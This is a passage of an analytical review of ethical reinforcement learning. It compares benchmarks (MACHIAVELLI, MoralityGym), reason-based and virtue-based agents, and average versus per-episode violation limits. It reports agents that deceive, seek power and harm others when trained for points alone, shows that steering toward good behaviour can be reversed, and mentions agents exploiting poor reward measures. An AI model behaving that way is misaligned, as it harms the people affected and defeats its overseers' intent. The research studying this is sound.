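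Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, think the multi-objective approach is particularly well suited to ethics, but they call the literature combining it with ethics "very limited". They propose four desirable properties for an ethical agent: it should serve its user's preferences, adapt as society changes, follow norms, and take other agents into account. None of the 13 existing methods they classify has more than two of these properties; four have two and nine have one.

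The claim about constrained multi-objective learning has a gap in its support. Deschamps and colleagues found a few systems that impose rules from above, including shields, but these had a single objective, and extending them to several remained a task for future research. They also knew of no work on agents that can add to their list of objectives, which an agent would need to do if, say, people came to care about the environmental impact of its driving.

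Zhong and colleagues had little to report on benchmarks. Few environments for multi-objective learning had become standard, and most of those were too simple for modern methods. Ethical Smart Grid was one of the few environments designed with ethics in mind. Its agents represent households that consume and share energy, and researchers can score the result on values such as equity. They welcome this and other shared resources but note that many are not yet popular.

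### MACHIAVELLI

A much larger shared test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, did exist by then. Pan, Chan and colleagues published it in 2023, and Vishwanath and colleagues included it in their review. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, in which an agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. Labels record whether each action breaks a moral rule (13 kinds of violation, including deception, stealing and killing), whether it increases the agent's power, and whether it makes other characters worse off. Thirty games form the test set.

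In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) experimented on ten of those 30 games, which they chose to cover different violations. They trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to score points in each game, and a second version with the "artificial conscience" from the 2023 paper. In the second version, a language model estimates how harmful each action is, and the training procedure subtracts a penalty from the value of any action whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold.

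The paper's own method leaves the points-only agent unchanged and steers it during play. Classifiers estimate which actions involve a given violation, and the system combines these estimates with the agent's action preferences. A setting called α determines the classifiers' weight, from 0 (only the agent's preferences count) to 1 (only the classifiers' estimates count).

The table gives points as a percentage of the maximum. In the other columns, the random agent scores 100 and lower is better.

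| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |
| Oracle that sees the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 66 |

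The conscience is a simple device, but it removed about nine-tenths of the violations that the points-only agent committed beyond the random agent's total, and it kept 93 per cent of the points. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their steered agents have even fewer violations. But at α = 0.5 the steered agent loses nearly half of its points to improve on the conscience's violation figure by about six, and at α = 1 it scores no better than an agent choosing at random. The comparison is also uneven, because each steered agent and each oracle targeted one type of behaviour and the table averages their results. The language model was LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so its row doesn't indicate how current systems would perform.

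The agent with a conscience still committed slightly more violations than an agent acting at random, and nobody would call random behaviour ethical. Agents that did less killing and physical harm also tended to do more deceiving and spying, which the totals don't show. This is probably because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad one thinks lying is. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried using their classifiers to encourage violations instead of discouraging them. This brought deception, killing and intended harm close to the levels of the points-only agent, so the better behaviour produced by training was not hard to undo.

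MACHIAVELLI is a better test than a gridworld with a forbidden square, but it leaves two gaps. First, each agent was trained and scored on the same game, although the classifiers were trained on one set of games and used on another. Second, the conscience is a fixed penalty with hand-chosen weights. Mujtaba and colleagues did not test a Lagrangian method, a Pareto front or ethical embedding, so their results cover only the simplest methods related to those in the review's claim.

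### Trolley problems with a stated metric

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a Lagrangian method on a benchmark of 98 small grid environments. They are based on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards fewer. The agent has to reach a goal square while trolleys threaten people, animals and robots, and it can pull levers or push bystanders. It receives a task reward for reaching the goal quickly and staying unharmed, and a separate moral cost for violating norms in a ranked list, called a morality chain.

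In one environment, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. Two norms apply: avoid causing harm by a personal act such as a push, and minimise deaths. The agent gets a mark from 0 to 1 on each norm, and its overall score is a weighted average of the marks. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm's weight is 1 plus the sum of the weights below it, all divided by 0.01. The higher of two norms therefore has a weight of 200, and the highest of three has a weight of 20,200.

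Applying this formula to the three choices gives the following scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The order is right for each ranking, but the numbers are easy to misread. Under the first ranking, an agent that lets two more people die than necessary loses only 0.002 and looks almost perfect.

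Rosen and colleagues trained agents on four rankings, with and without a norm of self-preservation. All the agents used proximal policy optimisation, a popular learning algorithm, or a close relative of it. One had only the task reward. One had the task reward minus a weighted moral cost, which is the plain penalty approach. Two were constrained: the Lagrangian agent, whose training adjusts the price of a violation, and one that used constrained policy optimisation, which tries to respect the cost limit at each update. These are four of the 14 results:

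| Scenario and top-ranked concern | Penalty | Constrained policy optimisation | Lagrangian | Task reward only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lever, fewest humans harmed | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Complex lever puzzle, fewest humans harmed | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Standard push, no personal harm | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice, no personal harm | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

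The random agent's score of 0.955 in the last row is probably another effect of the metric. An agent that moves at random rarely pushes anyone, and the metric gives nearly all of its points for not pushing.

Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe reinforcement learning methods often fail at such dilemmas, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The Lagrangian agent did badly, scoring below the random agent in 13 of the benchmark's 14 comparisons and no better than the agent with no moral signal in ten. But constrained policy optimisation beat the random agent in 12, and the simple penalty, the least sophisticated of the ethical methods, came first in all 14.

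It is unclear why the Lagrangian agent did so poorly. Rosen and colleagues combined all the norms into a single cost, with weights that may differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and set one limit on the total. A limit that is too loose, or a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts too slowly, could make the method fail even if it would do well with separate limits for separate duties. The penalty agent also had an advantage because its moral cost used the same weights as the final score, so its success shows that it could optimise the measure Rosen and colleagues defined.

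### "Much" is a modest word

Defenders of the review can reply that it claims only "much". A toy example can also prove that something is possible. One agent that learns to carry rubbish to a bin refutes the view that reward-maximisers can't be civil, and the theorem behind that agent applies to every finite environment that meets its assumptions. A penalty also did well in both of the larger tests, which is encouraging.

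This seems right as far as it goes, but showing that something is possible does not establish it or justify moving on. Researchers have no agreed list of ethical behaviours, so they cannot tell whether the methods cover "much" of them. The civility game, for example, might represent a tenth of what we want from machines or a thousandth.

Another practical reason not to move on too quickly from learning algorithms is that research on representing ethics depends on knowing how reliable those algorithms are. A proof about optimal policies doesn't show this. Suppose a team follows the review's advice and works on representation, and its agent behaves badly. The representation may be wrong, or the algorithm may have failed to optimise a good one. In MoralityGym, the penalty agent and the Lagrangian agent learned from the same moral cost, but the penalty agent nearly always did well and the Lagrangian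 agent nearly always did badly. A team that had tried only the Lagrangian agent could easily have blamed the norms.

### What a fair test would need

The tasks should be shared, and preferably designed by people with no stake in any of the methods. A team that invents both the method and the game will tend to invent a game that suits the method, even if the team is honest. Each method also needs a comparable amount of tuning. Testing a carefully tuned penalty against a Lagrangian agent with default settings is not a fair comparison. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) comes close to this standard. It scores four training methods under one protocol, but uses a single survival game and only three training runs per setting.

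The test should also include rival specifications of what the agent ought to do. Dargasz gives a small example, using the task in which a robot delivers a package and may have to rescue people from the water. One agent reasons about its obligations and gives one of them strict priority. The other is a multi-objective agent, built with the ethical embedding method, that maximises a weighted total. The multi-objective agent learned that it could save the person without setting off at once. It anticipated when someone walking along the shore would fall in, and turned to the rescue only after the fall. Some people will find this sensibly efficient and others appalling. This disagreement would not have come up if the multi-objective agent had been compared only with an agent that had no ethics.

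With a benchmark like MoralityGym, researchers could score every agent under every ranking, including those it was not trained on. In the bystander example, one ranking puts pulling the lever first and pushing last, while the other puts pushing first and pulling the lever second. An agent whose behaviour is tolerable under several rankings may be a better choice than one that is perfect under the ranking it was trained on.

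Some of the situations should be new to the agent. It would be useful to change details that don't matter morally, such as where the crowd stands, and separately change details that do, such as whether the person in the way can move aside. An agent that has learned the duty should ignore the first kind of change and respond to the second. Even small changes in the situations can affect the specification. In Dargasz's experiment, the algorithm that calculates the ethical weight returned 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, but Dargasz used 3.45 for training with random starting states.

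Finally, researchers should choose the measure before they see the results. Otherwise a team with a MACHIAVELLI agent can report only killing if killing fell, or total violations if deception rose but killing fell by more. They should also decide in advance how much task performance an agent may sacrifice, because an agent can avoid most violations by doing nothing useful. It would help to score two trivial agents first, one that acts at random and one that never acts. If either appears ethical, as the random agent did with its score of 0.955, the researchers can fix the measure before anyone trains an agent on it.

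## The case that morality does not fit the form of rewards and constraints

Better tests could show how often these agents behave well, but they would not satisfy some critics, who think moral decisions require something that rewards and constraints leave out. One of these critics, Marija Slavkovik, co-wrote the 2024 review with Vishwanath and Dennis. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Aleks Knoks and Slavkovik ask what would justify calling an agent's behaviour moral.

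### Four kinds of moral word

Metanormative theory studies the concepts that people use wherever there are standards, whether of morality, law or self-interest. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of someone choosing between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. They sort what we might say about such a choice into four categories:

| Category | Typical words | In the example |
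|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required, permissible | Donating is right |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better, worse | Donating is better than buying the ticket |
| Fittingness | justified, appropriate, unwarranted | Donating because people are dying is fitting; donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not |
| Reasons | reason for, reason against | That people are dying is a reason to donate |

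Unlike goodness, rightness has no degrees and no neutral point, at least on a simplified account in which every action is either right or wrong. Fittingness depends on why the agent acts, so two people can make the same donation and only one of them "gets things right".

Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish overall verdicts from contributory ones. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. Overall, you must save the child. But the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you owe your friend an apology afterwards. They favour machines that can explain their overall verdicts by pointing to contributory reasons.

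A reward is a number, so it can represent goodness, with 3 better than 1 and 0 neutral. It can't directly represent rightness, which has no degrees. Rewards can define rightness only through the policy, by counting an action as right if it belongs to the policy with the highest total moral reward. A rescue robot that breaks a window to reach a child may lose points for the window, but breaking it is right if the best policy includes it. A reward could also represent a reason, but most actions have several reasons for and against them, and combining these into one number loses the difference between a broken promise and a physical injury.

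Knoks and Slavkovik therefore want a separate reward function that contains only moral considerations. The ordinary task reward defines what is good for the agent, much as self-interest does for a person, and the policy that maximizes it may be morally bad. If a designer combines the two rewards into one, the best policy under the combined reward may be neither the most successful at the task nor the most moral, and the system doesn't specify what the moral policy would have been.

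The best reply is that their analysis covers actions, policies and rewards, but not constraints. A shield either allows an action or blocks it, just as an action in their account is either right or wrong. If a reward alone can't express that an action is wrong, designers have a good reason to combine rewards with constraints, as Vishwanath and colleagues recommend.

### Verdicts on three systems

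Knoks and Slavkovik apply these ideas to three of the approaches that supporters of the sufficiency view rely on. They credit Abel and colleagues with a "true ethical utility function", the kind of moral reward function they want. But they consider it incidental that the agent in "Cake or Death" learns a moral policy, because the agent chose that policy for its expected reward.

All of the reward in that example is ethical utility, so the objection matters only when the agent's expectations differ from the truth. If baking was right, the agent that kills because it has nobody to ask has done wrong, even though it followed the policy with the best expected score. But people face the same problem, and we don't usually say that a doctor who chose the treatment with the best odds behaved morally by accident.

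Knoks and Slavkovik criticise the Pac-Man system of Noothigattu and colleagues most harshly. The reward it inferred from demonstrations penalised eating a ghost by about 0.97, but also rewarded eating dots and clearing the maze. Because this reward mixes morality with success at the game, Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. That seems right about what the agent was optimising, but an observer can still count the ghosts it ate without access to its reward function.

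The approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues fares best, because its vector of moral rewards can represent several kinds of moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik object that its ranking treats the agent's own "achievement" as an ethical value. If achievement ranks above a moral value, the agent will sometimes sacrifice that value for its own success. Designers can avoid this by always ranking achievement last.

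The other objection is to the fixed ranking itself, and it is harder to answer. Any gain on a higher value beats any loss on a lower one, so neither ranking of welfare and promises gets every case right. If welfare ranks higher, the agent correctly breaks its dinner promise to save the drowning child, but it would also break the promise to spare a stranger a moment's inconvenience. If promises rank higher, the agent goes to dinner and lets the child drown.

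An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can break a promise to a friend to save a child's life, yet keep the promise when breaking it would only spare a minor inconvenience. For example, keeping the promise could be worth 10 points, saving the life 1,000 and avoiding the inconvenience 1. So this objection applies to strict rankings, but not to rewards in general.

Fixed weights also fail in some cases. If the friend obtained the promise by lying, the promise may give the agent no reason to go to dinner, even if almost nothing counts against going. A reward function can probably represent this, since rewards can depend on the state and a designer could set the value of keeping the promise to zero in that case. But the state would have to record how the agent came to make the promise, and someone would have to think of the exception and work out the right answer beforehand.

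Knoks and Slavkovik claim that, other things being equal, an approach is more promising the better we can understand it in these terms. They don't treat this criterion as decisive.

### Acting for the right reasons

Other critics want agents that can cite their reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that a host who serves a vegan lunch need only say that it seemed right, but that we would expect more from a machine. An agent that could say only that its choice maximised the reward would explain little more than the host does.

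Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, proposed a design to meet this demand. They require the agent's action to be justified and set aside which action is right in a dilemma. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that exist favour it. An agent that hasn't learned that drowning people need help might be internally justified in walking past someone who is drowning, but not externally justified.

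Baum and colleagues argue that reward-based methods assume moral quality can be measured in numbers, and leave the agent without a justification it can state. Dargasz adds that these methods commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Fixed rules commit the designer to deontology, which judges actions by whether they conform to duties. Reasons are supposed to avoid both commitments, because people with different theories can agree that someone's drowning is a reason to help. This is plausible for easy cases, but the choice of theory matters again when two reasons conflict and somebody has to rank them.

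Dargasz built a working version for the task of carrying a package over a narrow bridge. It uses a logic of "default rules" by the philosopher John Horty, in which a rule holds unless something overrides it. The agent starts with no moral rules and can learn two: if a person is on the bridge, don't push anyone in; if a person is in the water, rescue them as quickly as possible. At each step, it does the following:

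1. It reads the morally relevant facts from labels attached to the current state.
2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger.
3. It checks whether any action would comply with all of them. If none would, the higher-ranked rule prevails, and if the rules have no ranking, the agent chooses between them at random.
4. If the remaining rules include a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network for that task takes over. If they include only prohibitions, a shield removes the unsafe actions and the delivery network chooses among the rest.
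5. A "moral judge" may then correct the agent, by naming the duty that it neglected and the fact that gave rise to the duty. The agent adds this rule if it's missing and ranks it above the rules it has just acted on.

Suppose the agent walks past a drowning person. The judge says "rescue, because someone is in the water", and the agent gains its second rule. Later, it finds someone blocking the bridge while another person drowns on the far side. It hasn't ranked the two rules yet, happens to choose the one against pushing, and waits. The judge repeats the correction, so the agent ranks rescue above not pushing. Next time, it crosses at once, and an observer can see which fact and which rule made it cross.

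The judge in the experiments was a program with fixed rules, although Dargasz eventually wants people to do the judging. The architecture enforces its prohibitions with a shield, a familiar device from safe reinforcement learning. A neural network estimates the risk that an action will push someone off the bridge, and the shield blocks the action if the estimate exceeds 0.8. For positive duties, the architecture relies on rewards, and another network learns from an ordinary reward how to carry out rescues. The rules about reasons determine which of these components is in control.

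### Good reasons and bad outcomes

In 1,000 test episodes, Dargasz's reason-based agent delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes where somebody fell in. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always because rescue had priority. A multi-objective agent, trained by ethical embedding in the same environment, pushed nobody and carried out rescues in all 874 episodes where somebody fell in. It encountered more falls because it waited at the dangerous spot, whereas the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

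Dargasz regards the multi-objective agent's willingness to wait for the bridge to clear as overfitting, because the agent relied on how long a person takes to drown, a quirk of the simulation that she assumed the judge didn't know. She also argues that total reward is the wrong measure for an agent not designed on the assumption that only outcomes matter.

This is a fair defence when the drowning time is a quirk, but it is less convincing when the odds are real. Dargasz placed the reason-based agent in the dilemma 1,000 times at each of three levels of risk, with a 50 per cent chance that a collision would push the person into the water:

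| Chance of drowning at each step | Pushes | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

When the risk was highest, the agent pushed someone in on nearly half of its attempts and failed at most of the rescues. It had the same reason for its choice every time. Dargasz argues that the reasoning is still sound if the judge doesn't know the odds, but accepts that people may resent the priority the agent was taught.

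The first two rows show an advantage of the reason-based agent. An agent that maximises expected reward might change its behaviour when the risk rises from 10 to 11 per cent, merely because the designer's numbers put the threshold there, whereas the reason-based agent won't. But some differences in risk surely matter morally, and Dargasz agrees that the agent should in principle be able to consider them.

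An agent with good reasons may also not know how to act on them. When Dargasz changed where people fell into the water, from the shore to a bridge, the reason-based agent still recognised its duty but often went to the old spot. It made 99 rescues in 396 episodes in which someone fell, and the multi-objective agent made 61 in 791. Repairing the reason-based agent took only a new rescue network, whereas the multi-objective agent needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining.

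In another test, a person who had been blocking the left bridge stood on the right one instead. The reason-based agent pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 episodes. It never detected a conflict between its duties, because its guard network had learned to treat only the left bridge as risky. The multi-objective agent pushed people off 195 times.

Rewards also determine what each duty means in practice. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the guard network learned only to prevent collisions, because only pushes were penalized. Dargasz avoided giving a point for each rescue because the agent might have learned to push people in to rescue them. The reason-based design doesn't need rewards to settle conflicts between duties, but someone still has to write good rewards for each duty.

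Its ranking is also as rigid as the one that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise. Horty's logic has a more flexible version, with rules about which rule takes priority. Dargasz suggests that not pushing could take priority whenever the agent can wait and still expect a good enough chance of a successful rescue. Someone would then have to set the minimum acceptable chance, which brings back a numerical trade-off, although an explicit one.

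Graff raises a more basic objection in *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026). He argues that present and foreseeable AI systems don't have moral reasons, because they don't share in the human "form of life", and that it is misleading to explain their outputs by citing reasons. He also argues that they lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features of a situation matter. Dargasz's agent doesn't need this skill, because it gets labels that show when someone is drowning.

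A defender could drop the claim that the rules are the agent's own reasons and keep the practical benefit that people can see which rule determined an action and correct it. Graff himself thinks that systems that respond to morally relevant features may be feasible in limited domains. For such systems, he proposes a version of Horty's logic with numerical weights, which would let several weak reasons together outweigh a strong one. This brings the logic closer to a weighted sum.

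### Habits that survive temptation

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, start from virtue ethics, which puts character before rules or outcomes. They consider rules brittle because designers have to write them in advance and because rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations. They add that an agent can comply with a rule without acquiring any lasting disposition. They also argue that a single reward hides trade-offs between values and can lead the agent to exploit a poor measure of what people want.

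They treat a virtue as a stable habit of the whole policy. An honest agent, for example, should stay honest when the incentive to lie grows or when it works with different partners. They therefore propose tests that change the incentives or the partners and measure how much of the habit remains.

One method they recommend developing, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts with a "virtue prior", a policy that represents good habits. Training maximises E[R] − λL, where E[R] is the expected return, L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of the prior, and λ sets the weight on L. In an earlier experiment inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, a larger λ brought the agent's behaviour closer to the prior.

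Suppose the parcel robot's choice of route is a single decision, and the prior takes the short cut on 10 per cent of trips. The short cut earns six points more than the way round, so a robot that takes it with probability p maximises 10 + 6p − λ(p − 0.1)². The best p is 0.1 + 3/λ, which is 20 per cent when λ is 30. If the advantage of the short cut doubles to 12 points, p rises to 30 per cent. The robot's departure from its habit grows in proportion to the short cut's advantage. A larger λ keeps the robot closer to the prior's 10 per cent, but never takes it below that.

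In this form, virtue is still a term in a single number that the agent maximises. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether designers can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to one reward. They suggest that if designers can't, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

Their roadmap also keeps multi-objective and constrained reinforcement learning, the methods whose sufficiency is in dispute. It gives each virtue its own reward, so that the trade-offs stay visible, and adds constraints to limit harm. In the proposed architecture, a "Deontic Guard" first removes any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A "Context Router" then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian policy, which aims at the best outcomes. Agents would learn when to switch policies by interacting with others, and would pick up good habits by observing imperfect examples.

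Ghasemi and Crowley present this as a conceptual framework, without experiments. Someone who thinks existing methods are sufficient could accept most of it as advice on how to use them. The demand that good behaviour persist when incentives change also concerns behaviour, so researchers can test it without deciding whether the agent has a character.

### Compliant behaviour or justified decisions

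The reason-based critics disagree more deeply with the sufficiency view, because they are concerned with an agent's reasons for acting. Vishwanath and colleagues make a claim about *behaviour*, so an agent that complies for a bad reason, or for no reason, could satisfy it. Their claim is also compatible with Slavkovik's later paper, which asks what else must be true for us to be justified in calling the behaviour moral.

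Researchers who study language models have a similar dispute. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (the ability to produce them for appropriate reasons). In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests for concentrating on verdicts and often using scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features. The labels in the bridge world also highlight these features for Dargasz's agent.

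Language models can at least find many such features themselves. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier models identified 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in human-written rubrics for analysing moral cases, and their own rubrics contained more than twice as many distinct considerations as the human ones. But *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell good moral reasoning from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict. A model may list excellent reasons that had no influence on its answer. The rules of Dargasz's agent do select its behaviour, but it has only two.

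Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities give two reasons for wanting justification as well as good behaviour, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's report on their 2026 paper in *Nature*. The first is that moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will behave reliably at scale. The second is that showing how and why a system responds to a moral situation is crucial for public trust.

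If justification matters only as evidence of how a system will behave, it has to be weighed against other evidence, such as tests in unfamiliar situations or a proof that a shield blocks certain actions. The bridge experiments suggest that readable reasons are useful evidence but far from sufficient. On this view, the dispute is about how to predict behaviour, and good performance could settle it in favour of constrained and multi-objective methods.

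If people are entitled to reasons, a machine needs more than good behaviour. A pedestrian may be satisfied with a parcel robot that never knocks anyone over, however it works inside. But a patient whom a machine has passed over for an organ transplant can reasonably ask which considerations counted against them, and they could not learn this from a record of excellent allocations.

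## Limits on average violations and limits on every episode

A record of good behaviour is usually an average, and two agents with the same average can treat people very differently. Suppose a delivery robot can follow any of three policies, and a violation means knocking into someone:

| Policy | Return in every episode | Violations in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

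The people who share the pavement with the robot will tolerate at most two violations per episode. B is the best choice, because A exceeds their limit and C delivers nothing. Yet the two most common ways of training the robot never result in B.

### Weights and average limits

If the robot loses w points per violation, A scores 10 − 4w, B scores 4 − 2w and C scores 0. A beats B when w is below 3, and C beats B when w is above 2. Every weight is below 3 or above 2, so none selects B. If a designer gradually raises the penalty, the robot switches from four violations to none at a weight of 2.5.

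On a graph of return against violations, the straight line from C to A passes through a return of 5 at two violations. B earns only 4, so it lies below the line and off the convex hull. Weighted sums can select only policies on the hull. If B earned 6, it would be on the hull, and any weight between 2 and 3 would select it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example of why someone might want a policy inside the hull. A mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no pair of weights would select it.

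Now suppose the designer replaces the penalty with a limit of two violations per episode on average. The robot does best by tossing a coin before each episode, following A on heads and C on tails. It then averages two violations and a reward of 5, which beats B. But half of its episodes contain four violations, twice what people will tolerate. The Lagrangian method would settle on a penalty of around 2.5 per violation, where A and C tie and B is a point behind.

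A cap of two violations in every episode rules out A, and therefore the coin toss, so the robot follows B. The cap lowers average return by one point.

Tightening the average limit makes bad episodes rarer, but each one is just as bad. With a limit of one, the robot follows A in a quarter of its episodes, and each of those still has four violations. A low enough average limit also bounds the probability of a violation, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a suitably chosen cost. If there are at most 0.05 violations per episode on average, at most 5 per cent of episodes can contain one. But this average limit is stricter than a direct 5 per cent limit on the probability. A robot that follows A in 5 per cent of episodes meets the direct limit but averages 0.2 violations per episode. To meet the average limit, it could follow A in only 1.25 per cent of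 episodes.

Another possible remedy is to forbid coin tosses, which the survey says may be inappropriate anyway when a policy decides a patient's treatment. A robot that had to stick to one of the three policies would pick B even under the average limit. But real episodes also differ in where they start and what happens in them. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum under an average limit. The agents learned to favour safety from some starting positions and the task from others, so they met the limit on average while some episodes went far over it.

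### Judging before or after averaging

Let G be the list of an episode's totals, here its return and its number of violations. Let u be a utility function, which turns a list of totals into one number, and let E stand for the average over episodes. The average criterion, u(E[G]), applies u to the average totals. The per-episode criterion, E[u(G)], applies u to each episode's totals and then averages the results. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns.

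For the robot, let u equal the return if there are at most two violations, and zero otherwise:

| Policy | Average totals | u(E[G]) | E[u(G)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 and 2 | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss wins under the average criterion because its average totals look acceptable, but it scores zero under the per-episode criterion because half of its episodes break the cap and the other half earn nothing.

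The two criteria always agree if u is linear, meaning a weighted sum. With a weight of 1 per violation, A scores 6 and C scores 0, so the coin toss averages 3. Averaging the totals first gives 5 − 2, which is also 3. So a designer who uses a weighted sum never has to choose between the criteria, and may not notice that they can differ.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call the average criterion perhaps the most common one. It suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average electricity use, but not a patient who will undergo a treatment once and gains nothing from other patients' good results.

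B and the coin toss produce the same number of violations in the long run. If every violation is a minor collision with a different pedestrian, the coin toss does no more harm than B and delivers more parcels. The usual ethical argument for the per-episode criterion is that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another, which is true but doesn't settle whether to use that criterion.

The argument holds only if it matters how violations are distributed. It can matter because harm may grow faster than the number of violations, as when one person receives several small doses of a poison. It can also matter for fairness. If each episode is a different patient, the coin toss gives half of the patients four violations each and the rest none, and the patients with four can object that the others' good luck doesn't compensate them.

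Designers also have to decide what counts as an episode. If they split each delivery round into two episodes but keep the cap at two violations per episode, they double the number of violations allowed per round.

Some duties apply over several periods at once. Mertens and colleagues imagine a firm that assigns three employees to three tasks involving a toxic substance. Ignoring random variation, the worst task exposes the most skilled employee to a dose of 17.5 a day, and the other two to 28 and 56. In their model, harm rises steeply at around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. If the firm considered only daily doses, it would always give the worst task to the most skilled employee, who would accumulate 525 in 30 days. It would share the task if it considered only monthly doses, but a single day of it could harm either of the other two. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods apply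 the utility function at one timescale, and that nobody has yet optimised for several together.

### What a single reward cannot express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how far the problem with weighted sums extends. A Markovian reward is a number that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate say a reward expresses a task if it ranks all possible policies correctly from best to worst.

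They prove that if any Markovian reward can express a task with several objectives, then a weighted sum of the objectives can too. No Markovian reward can therefore express a rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out strict rankings of objectives, rules that judge a policy by its worst objective, and rules that maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold.

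In the delivery robot example, under an average limit of two violations, the coin toss ranks above C because it earns more, and C ranks above A because A breaks the limit. But any single reward gives the coin toss a score halfway between those of A and C, so no single reward can rank the coin toss above both.

This is compatible with the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that suitable weights reproduce a strict ranking of values. They needed only the best policy to rank first, whereas Skalse and Abate require the whole order to be right. If only the best policy matters, a designer can make B optimal by rewarding the robot for doing what B does. Skalse and Abate ask for more because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This requirement makes sense for a robot with a camera and a neural network, but matters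 less in a grid world that an algorithm can solve exactly.

Another of their theorems shows that if two Markovian rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one reward's total for an episode is always a fixed multiple of the other's plus a constant. Designers therefore can't generally reshape a reward so that the fourth violation in an episode counts for more than the first. Nor can they apply a curve to the total reward to make an agent prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing.

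There is an exception when the state reveals everything that has happened so far, as in an environment where no two paths lead to the same state. A reward based on the state can then depend on the past.

Skalse and Abate also discuss tasks that concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". For any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses such a task, but writing it requires detailed knowledge of that environment, and no single reward works in every environment. A duty to remain able to help people in trouble would have the same problem.

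### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

These theorems bear on an earlier and broader hypothesis. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs perception to find nuts and memory to recover them. By reward they mean a single number, which they say can represent risk-averse utilities and weighted combinations of objectives. They do not argue that reward is enough for ethics, and they distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis" that rewards can represent all goals.

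Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as strict rankings, and that weighted sums miss policies like B. They also argued that an agent with separate scores can adapt almost immediately when people's priorities change, while one that has only received the total has to learn again.

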